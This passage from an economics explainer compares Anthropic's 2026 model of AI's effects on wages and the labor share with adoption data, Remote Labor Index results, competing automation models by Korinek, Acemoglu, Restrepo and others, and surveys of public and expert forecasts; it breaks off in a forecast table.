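None of these sources measures whether payment for the work passes from a worker to the owners of capital, which is what *ψ* represents in the model. When an employee has Claude translate a document, Anthropic counts that as automation because the employee has delegated the whole task. But the employee is still on the payroll and has probably moved on to other work, so to the employer this looks like a worker who gets more done. Conversely, AI that only assists customer service staff can let a company run the same service with fewer of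 them.

Conversation data therefore give only a rough estimate of *ψ*, and probably overstate it as long as firms keep the staff whose tasks they delegate. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 best supports a value near the modest scenario's 50 percent. If *ψ* were 50 percent and everything else matched the substantial scenario, the labor share would fall by about 2.7 percentage points instead of 3.9.

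Anthropic's own staff may be further along. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, employees' AI agents were working six hours for every hour that an employee worked. Junior technical positions had come to make up a smaller share of the company's hiring. Employees had also taken on "meta-work", such as building tools to track what the agents were doing. The reinstatement ratio measures this kind of new human work, and the extreme scenario assumes that none appears. An AI developer is an unusual employer, and an hour of an agent's time is not equivalent to an hour of a person's, so these figures are better evidence of what is possible than of the economy today.

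### Adoption in 2026

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the newest official write-up of the Census survey, reports that 17 to 20 percent of businesses used AI between mid-December 2025 and early May 2026, and that 20 to 23 percent expected to be using it within six months. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* charts data up to 9 August by firm size, and shows AI use ranging from roughly a fifth of the smallest employers to more than a third of the largest. Most firms are small, so the overall share was probably a little above 20 percent.

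These figures are not directly comparable with the older ones because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025. It had asked whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). Under the narrower question, the share of firms using AI rose from 4.6 percent at the start of 2024 to 10 percent before the change, according to Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group. A chart that joined the two series would show AI use almost doubling when the question changed.

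The growth rates on either side of the break can still be compared with the paper's scenarios. In the first year after mid-2026, the model's *d* grows by 23 percent under modest change, 56 percent under substantial change and 89 percent under extreme change. Allen (2026) calculates in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that the share of firms using AI rose by 68 percent in the year to September 2025. From the turn of the year to August 2026, the share rose from 18 percent to a little over 20 percent, a yearly growth rate of perhaps 15 to 35 percent. By this measure, adoption grew at about the substantial scenario's pace or faster in 2025 and has since slowed to roughly the modest scenario's pace.

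The count of firms misses much of what *d* is meant to measure. A firm counts the same whether a few employees use AI to draft emails or agents handle most of its invoices. Many people also use AI at work without any decision by their employer. Allen notes that about 41 percent of individuals in a separate survey used generative AI for work in November 2025, with the fastest growth in the latest quarter. So the data are compatible with the number of users growing slowly while the amount each of them uses AI grows quickly.

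At the start of 2027, *d* is about 11, 13 and 14 percent in the three scenarios. A survey would have to count task instances accurately to distinguish the scenarios.

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026) reports on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and the most valuable uses of AI often required companies to reorganize roles around it. Reorganization takes time, which supports the slower adoption paths. Reduced hiring also fits the model, in which firms first shrink by not replacing people who leave. But all 58 companies were Anthropic customers, so they cannot represent firms in general.

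### What the Remote Labor Index adds

Capability has risen much faster than these adoption figures. In the Remote Labor Index, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues give AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and judge how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. When they introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 when it announced the model, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

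A sixteenfold rise in 13 months does not by itself point to the extreme scenario, because the model's results depend on the product of *m* and *d*, which is the share of task instances in which people actually use AI. If new models could suddenly affect half of all tasks, but actual use stayed at the 1.4 percent of instances that the paper assumes for mid-2026, *m* would be 50 percent, *d* would be just under 3 percent, and wages and GDP would be the same as before.

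The cost saving from using an agent also depends on the cost of running it and checking its work, not just on its success rate. For example, suppose a freelancer charges $100 for a project, an agent's attempt costs $5, and checking the result costs $15. At a success rate of 2.5 percent, trying the agent first and hiring the freelancer when it fails would cost $117.50 on average, which is more than hiring the freelancer directly. At 41.3 percent, it would cost $78.70, a saving of 21 percent. That is still less than the 26 percent saving per use in the modest scenario.

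The example shows why adoption can stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly once success rates are high enough to make an attempt worthwhile. Adoption also depends heavily on how long it takes to check the output. Wilmers and colleagues found that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

Freelance projects are also easier to hand over than most office work because they come with a written brief and a definite end product, and they rarely depend on knowing a company's customers or colleagues. The split between wages and capital income depends on whether new human work appears and how fast investors can supply computing power, but the index contains no information about either.

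The modest scenario assumes that AI can affect only about a third of knowledge work in 2030. That assumption is hard to defend when agents already complete two in five freelance projects. If the modest outcome does come about, slow adoption is now a more likely reason than limited AI capability.

### What the model leaves out

Korinek and colleagues list most of the model's omissions. Some would make the results worse for workers and some better. The largest omission concerns the return to capital. In standard growth theory, people who expect to be much richer soon want to spend more now, so they save only if the return is higher. Under a common assumption about preferences, each extra percentage point of consumption growth requires an extra percentage point of return.

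The model has no such link. In the substantial scenario, GDP growth in the year to 2030 is 3.4 points above normal, but the net return to capital rises by only half a point. Korinek and colleagues plan to include the link in a future version.

By the paper's first-order equation, a rise in the net return from 6.5 to about 7.5 percent would be enough to cancel the entire average wage gain in the substantial scenario, and a larger rise would turn it into a loss. A higher return would also lower the labor share further. Foreign savings would reduce these effects, because investors in slower-growing countries would have less reason to demand a higher return, but leaving out any rise in the return still makes the published wage figures look optimistic.

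The model also leaves out progress on work that machines already do, which would have the opposite effect. It holds capital's productivity fixed on the tasks capital performed before 2024, so AI cannot make existing factories, warehouses or software run any better. If AI made capital 5 percent more productive at those tasks by 2030, the labor share would be about one percentage point higher and the average wage about 3 percent higher, a larger wage gain than in the substantial scenario's main version. A 5 percent improvement over several years seems plausible, so this omission could offset much of the previous one.

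More than one reviewer argued that the model underestimates how far AI could speed up research. In the model, the share of GDP spent on research is the same with or without AI, so AI helps research only by making the economy larger. A 5 percent increase in output raises yearly productivity growth from 1.00 percent to at most 1.05 percent. By 2030, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger than on the no-AI path, even under extreme change. Korinek and colleagues say this is probably a lower bound, because their setup cannot produce the explosive growth found in some other models, where research and automation speed each other up.

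The effect of faster research on wages depends on what the research discovers. Ideas that make people more productive at everything would raise pay. According to the paper's formulas, each additional 1 percent in the stock of ideas raises the average wage by about 0.8 percent and barely changes the labor share. Research that produces better AI would instead move the economy toward the extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues do not model that feedback loop and treat its results as part of the assumed gain per use.

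The scenarios stop at 2030 mainly because of robotics. In the model, AI automates no work in construction, care or transport, which is why pay there rises so much. Capable robots would automate some of that work, lower the labor share further and eliminate the occupations that displaced knowledge workers would otherwise move into. The 33.6 percent wage gain for all other workers in the extreme scenario would be the first result to stop holding. The effect on the average wage is less certain, because robots would also make goods cheaper, and how much of that gain reached workers would again depend on the supply of capital.

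The model also leaves out shortfalls in demand. It assumes firms can always sell what they produce, so no waiter loses a job because a laid-off accountant stops eating out. Including this effect would lower employment and pay, most of all in the extreme scenario, where nearly 12 percent of the labor force is unemployed and income has shifted toward owners of capital, who tend to spend less of it. The labor share could still rise while workers lose income, because profits often fall faster than payrolls early in a recession.

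Data center construction, by contrast, supports wages and the labor share for now, because it raises pay and employment for electricians and construction workers before AI has made anyone more productive. That effect reverses if the building stops, and construction also competes with other investment for funds. The model excludes the demand that construction creates, and several reviewers asked for this to be stated more clearly. Comparisons of the scenarios with current GDP figures have to allow for it, because growth from a construction boom is easy to mistake for growth from the use of AI.

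Reviewers also objected that the model does not follow individual workers and so gives only a coarse picture of what losing a job costs. Anthropic responded to the open criticisms together, agreeing that many are limitations of the current model and saying it plans to address many in future versions. The paper lists differences in skill, job tenure, region and firms' ability to adopt AI as possible additions. Version 1.0, from September 2026, appears to be the only release so far, so the published wage results still omit the link between growth and the return to capital.

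## What other economic models say about wages and the labor share

Economists who model automation disagree more about wages than about the labor share. In some models the average worker always gains, and in others wages collapse. Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how much the return on capital must rise before investors supply more of it, and about whether any work remains that only people can do. The supply of capital matters most over the next few years, and the amount of work left to people matters more over several decades.

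### Why average pay rises if capital is plentiful

In *Robot Arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2019) concluded that new technology raises the average worker's wage if investment goods, such as machines and buildings, become cheaper relative to consumer goods, as most data suggest they have. The result assumes competitive markets, constant returns to scale (doubling every input doubles output) and an unchanged interest rate.

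The 2017 version of *Robot Arithmetic* includes a short proof for an economy with a single good. Leaving out intermediate inputs, workers receive whatever output remains after firms have paid for capital:

*wL* = *F*(*K*, *L*, *θ*) − (*r* + *δ*)*K*.

Here *F* is output, *θ* is the state of technology, *r* is the return on capital and *δ* is depreciation. Better technology raises output directly, and it usually leads firms to use more capital as well. But firms already use capital up to the point where one more machine adds just enough output to cover its own cost, so the extra capital takes nothing from wages. If the return stays the same, the whole direct gain goes to workers. If the return changes, the gain to workers is

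*L* × Δ*w* ≈ (extra output from the same inputs) − *K* × Δ*r*.

In the Anthropic model, capital is worth about three and a half times yearly output. Each percentage-point rise in the return on capital therefore moves about 3.5 percent of output from workers to owners, and the average worker gains only if the technology raises output by more than that.

Caselli and Manning treat a rising return as hypothetical because they see no particular reason why technology would change how much people value the present over the future. They also compare economies that have fully adjusted to their technology, meaning that investors have built all the capital it makes worth building. Their analysis therefore does not cover a higher return during a period of fast growth, and their result does not rule out years of lower pay before the adjustment is complete.

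The average wage can also rise while some workers lose. Caselli and Manning prove that at least one kind of worker must gain from better technology, but others can lose. If people can choose their occupation freely, everyone gains, because pay in all occupations rises or falls together. They consider free choice a reasonable approximation over long periods, since employment in different occupations has changed enormously while relative wages have changed only modestly. In the Anthropic scenarios, the wage gap between knowledge workers and everyone else arises because the period is too short for enough workers to change occupations.

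The labor share can still fall under this result, because the capital stock can grow so much that workers receive a smaller fraction of a larger economy. The result also does not apply to every economy. If robots needed a scarce mineral, the gain could go to the mineral's owners, and if new technology let firms charge higher markups over cost, wages could fall.

### What changes when capital needs a higher return

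Moll and colleagues supply the reason for a rising return that Caselli and Manning did not find, which is that family fortunes do not last. In the long run, the return on wealth in their model settles at

*r* = *ρ* + *pσα*.

In this formula, *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future, *p* is how often families lose their wealth, and *α* is capital's share of income after depreciation. Here *σ* measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption, not the elasticity across tasks.

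If families never lost their wealth, *p* would be zero and the return would always equal *ρ*, which is Caselli and Manning's case. If *p* is positive, automation raises capital's share and therefore the return, permanently. Above some critical value of *p*, the average wage falls even in the long run.

This mechanism could explain why the US labor share fell without a boom in investment. Capital's share of income equals the rental price of capital times the ratio of capital to output. In Moll and colleagues' simulation, that share rises by about a quarter between 1980 and 2014. If the rental price stayed the same, the capital stock would have to grow by about a quarter relative to output. A rental price about one percentage point higher reduces the required growth to 15 percent.

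Moll and colleagues estimate that the return investors earn on all their wealth, including shares and businesses, rose by 0.5 to 2 percentage points, even though interest rates on safe government debt have fallen since 1980. They argue that this broader return is the relevant measure. The estimate fits their mechanism but does not establish it, since other economists attribute the growing gap between safe and risky returns to market power or to a higher price for risk.

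Both of these models imply that more saving is good for wages. Daron Acemoglu gives examples where a larger capital stock lowers wages because it triggers more automation. In his growth model, the economy determines both how much work is automated and how fast workers become more productive. A higher saving rate leads to more automation, which lowers wages at first and slows their growth later, although capital and wages still grow together in the long run. The Anthropic model rules this out because it sets AI's reach in advance, so a more elastic supply of capital always helps wages in its reruns.

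### Acemoglu's small productivity gain

The capital stock hardly needs to adjust if AI changes only a few tasks. Acemoglu (2025) estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. This figure is the share of tasks that AI affects (4.6 percent) multiplied by the average cost saving (14.4 percent). The saving comes from a 27 percent cut in labor costs, which make up a little over half of total costs.

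These inputs nearly match those of Anthropic's modest scenario, where AI takes part in 4 percent of task instances and saves 26 percent on each. That scenario's productivity gain is about 0.7 percent (0.04 × 0.30 × 0.6), but it arrives by 2030 instead of over a decade. The substantial scenario's gain is nearly five times Acemoglu's ceiling.

Acemoglu expects AI to widen the gap between capital income and labor income. He expects it to add less inequality among workers than earlier automation did, because its effects are spread more evenly across demographic groups. But he finds no evidence that AI will make pay more equal. He also warns that some of the new work AI creates may be harmful, such as designing algorithms that manipulate people online. Such work would support the labor share without making people better off.

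The estimate of how many tasks AI affects relies on research from before AI agents could complete long projects, and it now looks low as a measure of what AI can do. It could still prove roughly right about how much firms will use AI if adoption stays slow.

### If machines can do nearly all work

In Korinek's earlier work with Donghyun Suh, automation first raises wages and then lowers them. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by the amount of computation a machine needs to perform them. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do every task people can do.) As technology improves, machines become able to perform more demanding tasks. If *Φ* is the fraction of tasks that machines can do and the elasticity across tasks is 0.5, output follows

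1/*Y* = *Φ*²/*K* + (1 − *Φ*)²/*L*

for as long as labor is scarcer than capital. The table applies their equations to an economy with three units of capital per worker, measured so that one unit of capital does as much as one worker on a task that both can perform.

| Share of tasks automated | Output (no automation = 1) | Wage (no automation = 1) | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
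| 25% | 1.71 | 1.65 | 96% |
| 50% | 3.00 | 2.25 | 75% |
| 60% | 3.57 | 2.04 | 57% |
| 70% | 3.95 | 1.40 | 36% |
| 75% or more | 4.00 | 1.00 | 25% |

At first, automation puts plentiful capital to work and lets people concentrate on fewer tasks, so wages more than double. Once more than half of tasks are automated, wages fall because too many people compete for the tasks that remain. At 75 percent, labor is no longer scarce, and some people work alongside machines on automated tasks, where they earn only what a machine would cost for the same work. Wages are then back where they started, even though a quarter of tasks still need people and output is four times as high.

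The table holds the amount of capital fixed, but in reality investors would add more. Korinek and Suh describe the outcome as a race between automation and capital accumulation, and they prove that wages must lie between two limits. The lower limit is the wage when capital is fixed. The upper limit is the wage when investors instantly supply all the capital firms want at an unchanged return. In that case, wages keep rising until machines can do the last task, and then they collapse.

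The collapse is compatible with Caselli and Manning's result because their assumption about the return on capital doesn't hold under full automation. When machines can do everything, each additional machine adds the same amount of output however many there already are, so further investment can no longer bring the return back down.

Korinek and Suh simulated four cases:

- **Business as usual:** Automation removes a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, so some always remain. Output and wages rise indefinitely, with growth of about 2 percent a year according to Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024).
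- **Full automation in 20 years:** Growth is far faster, but wages collapse as the last tasks disappear.
- **Full automation in 5 years:** The same happens sooner, with growth around ten times the business-as-usual rate.
- **A bout of automation:** AI quickly takes over a large block of work, but a long tail of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse, then recover once enough capital has accumulated to make labor scarce again.

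The 20-year and 5-year horizons are the ends of a range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023. The bout of automation most resembles Anthropic's extreme scenario, but that scenario ends in 2030, too early to show whether knowledge workers' pay would recover in the same way.

In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised September 2025), Trammell and Korinek question how low wages would settle after full automation. The final wage depends on how productive people are at tasks that machines can also do. We can't determine that productivity from past data, because different values fit the data equally well. The result that wages rise and later fall can therefore be sound even if the final level is a guess.

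### A vanishing labor share with rising wages

Trammell and Korinek's central finding is that full automation of production drives the labor share toward zero but has an uncertain effect on wages. Both outcomes depend on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor as a whole, which measures how easily machines can replace people overall. This differs from the elasticity of substitution across tasks, because two tasks can be poor substitutes for each other even when a machine and a person are perfect substitutes at each one.

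In the following illustration, labor starts with 60 percent of income, and capital then grows a hundredfold while the number of workers stays the same.

| Elasticity between capital and labor | Output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 times | 2.7 times | 99% |
| 1 | 6.3 times | 6.3 times | 60% |
| 2 | 21 times | 4.6 times | 13% |
| Perfect substitutes | 41 times | unchanged | 1.5% |

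Capital's share can keep rising only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above 1. Below 1, the rental price of capital falls proportionally more than capital grows relative to output, so capital's share shrinks. Trammell and Korinek cite a broad review of estimates that puts today's value at no more than 1. In the essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that Thomas Piketty's prediction of an ever-growing role for capital was wrong about the past for this reason, but will come true once AI and robots can replace workers.

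In the row with an elasticity of 2, the labor share falls to 13 percent, but wages still more than quadruple. Even a slight difference between what people and machines do well allows gains from trade. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If immigrants have different skills from the existing population, that population's total pay rises, although people whose skills are most like the immigrants' may lose.

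They also describe how wages could fall if better robots attract investment that would otherwise have gone into equipment for human workers. In their example, wages fall unless people's own productivity grows more than *α*/(1 − *α*) times as fast as robots improve, where *α* is the importance of equipment in human work. If *α* is one third and robots improve by 10 percent a year, human productivity would have to grow by more than 5 percent a year, about three times the wage growth on the no-AI path.

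Scarce land and minerals could also lower wages, but probably only if people and machines were nearly interchangeable. Natural resources account for less than 5 percent of income today. Under Trammell and Korinek's formula, wages would still rise at any elasticity of substitution between people and machines below 20, assuming a resource share of 5 percent and that all technological progress goes into machines.

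Trammell and Korinek expect the labor share to fall steeply at some point because full automation does not require a breakthrough in AI. If wages keep rising while the cost of a robot that can do human work stays the same, buying the robot eventually becomes worthwhile. Their argument gives no date, so it is of little use for predicting the labor share in 2030.

### Wages tied to the cost of computing

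In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, one of Moll's co-authors, reaches a similar conclusion about the labor share and a more definite one about pay. He assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work with enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He distinguishes essential work, which the economy cannot grow without, from work that could stay at a fixed level as the economy grows. Producing energy and advancing science are essential, while crafts and hospitality are not. Machines eventually take part in all of the essential work, because otherwise the fixed number of people doing it would limit growth. Some of the other work may stay entirely human.

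Pay stays above zero because the computing power needed to replace a person could produce something else. If the computing power needed to replace an accountant for a year could otherwise produce $50,000 of output, the accountant's wage settles at $50,000 and stays there however large the economy becomes. People in work that remains entirely human earn less than the cost of replacing them, since a higher wage would make automation worthwhile. Because GDP grows with computing power and wages do not, labor's share of income approaches zero.

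Restrepo expects average wages to remain higher than before AGI, while Korinek and Suh describe a wage collapse. Different baselines may explain part of the contrast. In Korinek and Suh's fixed-capital case, the wage after full automation equals the wage with no automation, and the collapse is a fall from the peak reached during partial automation.

Figures cited by Restrepo suggest that this outcome is far away. The world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations per second, and a human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains therefore have at least 80,000 times the computing power of all machines. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the stock of Nvidia's AI chips has been doubling about every ten months. If total computing power grew at that pace, machines would catch up in roughly 14 to 19 years. Even then, if AGI existed, labor's share could still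 be as high as one half. The calculation is crude, since having enough computing power doesn't mean anyone knows how to use it for a given job, but it makes a near-zero labor share by 2030 very unlikely.

### Physical work as a limit

Konrad Kording and Ioana Marinescu (2025) argue in the Brookings paper *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* that more intelligence eventually adds little output. They divide the economy into an intelligence sector, which AI can expand quickly, and a physical sector, which it cannot. Production requires both sectors, just as construction requires both design and building in Anthropic's example.

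If intelligence tasks account for 60 percent of spending, the elasticity of substitution between the intelligence and physical sectors is 0.5, and physical output stays fixed, then even unlimited intelligence raises total output to only 2.5 times its original level. A tenfold increase in intelligence raises it to 2.2 times that level, so further increases add little.

In Kording and Marinescu's baseline simulation, wages rise and then fall as AI automates more of the intelligence sector. Wages rise at first because automation makes the economy more productive and the people it displaces find useful work in the physical sector. They fall later because so many people have moved there that each additional worker adds less output. In the Anthropic scenarios, people change occupation too slowly to crowd physical work by 2030, but crowding would be more likely over a longer period.

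The later fall in wages depends on physical capital growing slowly. If investors could add buildings, vehicles and machinery at an unchanged return, Caselli and Manning's result would apply and the average wage could not fall. Capable robots would remove the limit on output, but they would also compete with people for physical work.

### Will people keep paying for human work?

Labor could also keep a share of income because customers want a person to do the job. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. In their model, wages keep growing even after machines can do everything, provided there are enough of these jobs. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sports, the arts, religious services and human oversight of AI as areas where demand for people might last.

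The outcome depends on how much people would spend on human services. Suppose they always spent 20 percent of their income on them, whatever machines could offer. Labor's share would fall from 60 percent to 20 percent and stay there, and wages would then grow as fast as GDP. In an economy ten times as large with the same number of workers, the average wage would be more than three times today's. If people instead spent a fixed amount of money on human services, wages would stay level and the labor share would approach zero as the economy grew.

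Trammell and Korinek point out that people never stopped spending money on horses and sailboats after motor vehicles and motorboats replaced them. This supports the second case better than the first, because spending that stays steady while the economy grows becomes a smaller share of it.

Restrepo doubts that the preference for human workers would survive a large enough difference in quality. He asks whether a patient would insist on a human therapist when an AI system offered the combined skill of the world's best therapists at any hour, and whether parents would refuse better medical care for a sick child because it lacked a human touch. His argument is stronger for services that people buy for their results than for chess tournaments or religious services, where human participation is part of what people want. Historical evidence doesn't settle how large that second group could become,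 because machines have never been able to do everything else.

The labor share could also stay constant while the economy grows rapidly. Trammell and Korinek show that this could happen if machines could build more machines without people, but a fixed share of spending on consumer goods still paid for human work. They set this case aside because it requires the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in producing consumer goods to be exactly 1.

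### Where the models agree

In nearly all of these models, automation lowers the labor share unless enough new human work appears, but pay can rise even when the share falls. Average pay is safest while some essential work still needs people and capital is easy to add. Anthropic's labor share result is therefore conventional, though its size depends on how much work AI takes over by 2030. The wage result is more sensitive to the supply of capital, and the Anthropic model makes less optimistic assumptions about that supply than Caselli and Manning or Moll and colleagues do.

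This agreement is less independent than one might expect from the number of papers. Korinek co-wrote the Anthropic paper as well as the scenarios with Suh and the review with Trammell. Restrepo co-wrote the model with Moll and has worked with Acemoglu on the theory of tasks that most of these papers use. He joined Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council in May 2025.

| Model | Main assumption | Average wage | Labor share | Time horizon |
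|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caselli and Manning | Capital is available at an unchanged return | Rises | Can rise or fall | Long run |
| Moll and colleagues | More capital requires a higher return | Can rise, stagnate or fall | Falls | Decades |
| Acemoglu | AI affects about 5% of tasks | Changes little | Falls slightly | 10 years |
| Korinek and colleagues | AI affects only knowledge work, and capital is moderately scarce | 0.7% to 9.7% above the no-AI path | Falls to between 59.4% and 45.2% | 2030 |
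| Korinek and Suh, business as usual | Some tasks always need people | Rises | Roughly stable | Indefinite |
| Korinek and Suh, full automation | Machines can eventually do every task | Rises, then collapses | Falls toward zero | 5 or 20 years |
| Trammell and Korinek | Machines replace people easily in all production | Can rise, stagnate or fall | Falls toward zero | Long run |
| Restrepo | Computing power can do all work and grows without limit | Levels off at the cost of replacing a person | Falls toward zero | Long run |
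| Kording and Marinescu | Physical work limits the gains from AI | Rises, then falls | Stays above zero | No fixed date |
| Lasting demand for human services | People always spend part of their income on human work | Eventually grows with GDP | Stays above zero | Long run |

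## What the public, economists and forecasters expect

In addition to their three scenarios, Korinek and colleagues ran the model on inputs from the Morning Consult survey, and the result was close to the substantial scenario. This result is the model's output rather than a forecast by the public. In a separate study, economists and forecasters predicted growth and the labor share directly and expected smaller changes by 2030.

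### From five answers to an economy

Morning Consult tested the questionnaire in three pilots of about 2,000 people each. It weighted the 10,980 adults in the final sample by age, gender, education, race, region and income. Korinek and colleagues then turned each answer into a model input.

| Question | Typical answer | Model input: median (middle half of respondents) | Substantial scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
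| When will AI do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional? | Six of the eight by 2030 | *m*: 0.44 (0.20 to 0.59) | 0.30 |
| Of the tasks AI can do, what share will people regularly use it for at work in 2030? | 40% | *d*: 0.40 (0.22 to 0.61) | 0.40 |
| Will AI do each of five tasks alone or with workers? | About half automation | *ψ*: 0.47 (0.25 to 0.65) | 0.75 |
| How long does a suitable task take with AI, compared with not using it? | A third less time | *a*: 0.44 (0.09 to 1.02) | 0.45 |
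| How long will someone displaced by AI need to find a job in a new occupation? | Eight months | Search discount: 0.064 (0.025 to 0.111) | 0.08 |

The model was run separately for each of the 3,259 people who answered all five questions about 2030. The other respondents either were randomly assigned 2027 or answered "not sure" too often, so the results leave out many of the least certain people.

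| Model result for 2030 | Median | Middle half of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| GDP, relative to the no-AI path | +8.6% | +3% to +19% |
| Average wage, relative to the no-AI path | +2.6% | 0% to +13% |
| Knowledge workers' wage, relative to the no-AI path | +0.6% | −2% to +7% |
| All other workers' wage, relative to the no-AI path | +6.4% | +1% to +22% |
| Labor share | 57.2% | 55% to 59% |
| Knowledge workers' jobs, change since mid-2026 | −4.2% | −9% to −1% |
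| Unemployment, all workers | 4.6% | 4% to 6% |

The public expected AI to be able to do more tasks than the substantial scenario assumes, but to automate a smaller part of what it does. These differences partly cancel. Multiplying the public's three median answers (0.44 × 0.40 × 0.47) gives automation of about 8 percent of the tasks people used to do, compared with 9 percent in the substantial scenario.

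On the explorer page, Anthropic puts the GDP gain from the typical respondent's answers at 10 percent, not 8.6 percent. The difference probably comes from the order of the calculation, though neither document explains it. The 8.6 percent figure is the median of 3,259 separate results. Entering the five median answers into the paper's equations once gives 10.8 percent with full employment, and unemployment would bring that closer to 10 percent. Anthropic also writes that the views of around 10 percent of respondents match the extreme scenario.

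### How far the conversion can be trusted

The survey provides no evidence that Americans expect workers' share to shrink, because the labor share would have fallen whatever they answered. Korinek and colleagues used the substantial scenario's values for the reinstatement ratio, the capital supply elasticity and wage rigidity for every respondent. With those values and full employment, no combination of answers can raise the labor share above 60 percent, so the answers affect only the size of the fall.

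The question about capabilities strongly affects that size. Each of the eight tasks counts for about 12 percent of knowledge work, whether it is a small firm's monthly bookkeeping or a Nobel-level discovery. Someone who expects AI to manage six of them by 2030 is therefore counted as expecting it to be capable of 71 percent of knowledge work. But Morning Consult also asked employed respondents what share of their own working hours goes to tasks that AI will do about as well as they can by 2030. The median answer among knowledge workers was 27 percent.

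Knowledge work makes up 62.4 percent of all work, so 27 percent of it is an *m* of about 0.17, below even the modest scenario's 0.20. With the other answers at their medians and full employment, the model's results change as follows.

| Source of *m* | *m* | GDP, relative to the no-AI path | Average wage, relative to the no-AI path | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-task list | 0.44 | +10.8% | +3.8% | 56.2% |
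| Workers' own hours | 0.17 | +3.9% | +1.4% | 58.6% |

Korinek and colleagues call the gap between the two answers common in surveys about new technology, and people may well underrate how much of their own job AI could do. But the task list is also flawed, because knowledge work in the model includes cashiers, teachers and surgeons, who spend little of their day on tax returns, contracts or software. Some respondents also seemed not to know what AI could already do. In August 2026, only 53 percent thought it could write routine business emails as well as a skilled professional, and 19 percent thought it never would. Neither version of *m* is a good measurement. One puts the public's expectations near the substantial scenario, and the other puts them about halfway between the substantial and modest scenarios.

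The wage results depend even more on the question about time savings. Respondents answered for a task that "today's AI" is well suited for, but Korinek and colleagues use the answer as the gain per use in 2030. About 30 percent of respondents reported no saving, and 49 percent reported a saving of at least half. The median falls almost exactly on the border between "a little less time" and "about half the time", so the published value of 0.44 is interpolated between them. The next table shows what each answer implies when the answers to the other questions stay at their medians, again with full employment.

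| Time needed with AI | Gain per use (*a*) | GDP, relative to the no-AI path | Average wage, relative to the no-AI path | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the same | 0 | +5.0% | −3.1% | 55.4% |
| A little less | 0.22 | +8.0% | +0.5% | 55.8% |
| About half | 0.69 | +13.7% | +7.3% | 56.6% |

If a few respondents switched to the next box, a plain median wage gain would move from almost nothing to 7 percent. The first row is also economically odd, because AI that saves no time still takes over tasks there and lowers wages, although firms would have no reason to pay for it.

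### What economists and forecasters predict

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked five groups directly for economic forecasts: 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. They collected the forecasts between October 2025 and February 2026, using a questionnaire that took eight hours on average. Several of the researchers work at the Forecasting Research Institute. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, in March.

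Participants forecast each outcome for 2030 and 2050, first without conditions and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid case, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, so it includes capable robots, which the Anthropic model leaves out. The cases describe only what AI can do, so participants had to judge how fast firms would use it. On average, economists gave the slow case a probability of 39 percent, the moderate case 47 percent and the rapid case 14 percent.

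| Average yearly GDP growth, 2025–2029 (median forecast) | Everything considered | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 2.5% | 3.7% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% |

These forecasts are five-year averages, so they should be compared with the Anthropic model's average growth over the same five years, not its growth rates for the single year before 2030. That average is about 2.3 percent in the modest scenario, 3.6 percent in the substantial one and nearly 8 percent in the extreme one. The economists' overall forecast is a little above the modest scenario, and their forecast for rapid progress is a little below the substantial one. Even if progress is rapid, the economists see less than a one-in-ten chance that growth will average more than about 6.4 percent.

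The public's row provides another check on Anthropic's conversion. Karger and colleagues asked people directly about growth, and the median answer was 2.4 percent a year. The Morning Consult answers imply about 3.7 percent after conversion. The two samples differ, and Karger and colleagues showed participants historical data, which may have pulled their forecasts toward past growth. Still, people who expect very capable AI do not necessarily expect the economy that the model derives from it.

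### What the forecasts imply for pay

Karger and colleagues' main results include the labor share and median household income, but no wage forecast. Their labor share, 55.5 percent in 2025, is measured differently from the model's 60 percent, so only the changes are comparable. Economists expect it to fall by 1.2 percentage points by 2030, or by 3.5 points if AI progress is rapid, which is close to the 3.9-point fall in the substantial scenario. They expect a labor share of 50 percent in 2050, or 45 percent if progress is rapid. The AI experts expect 40 percent in the rapid case.

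The wage equals the labor share times output per worker, so the economists' forecasts of the labor share and labor productivity together imply a path for wages. The last row of the table assumes that each productivity growth rate holds for five years.

| Economists' median forecasts for 2030 | Everything considered | Slow AI progress | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor productivity growth, per year | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
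| Labor share | 54.3% | 55.0% | 54.0% | 52.0% |
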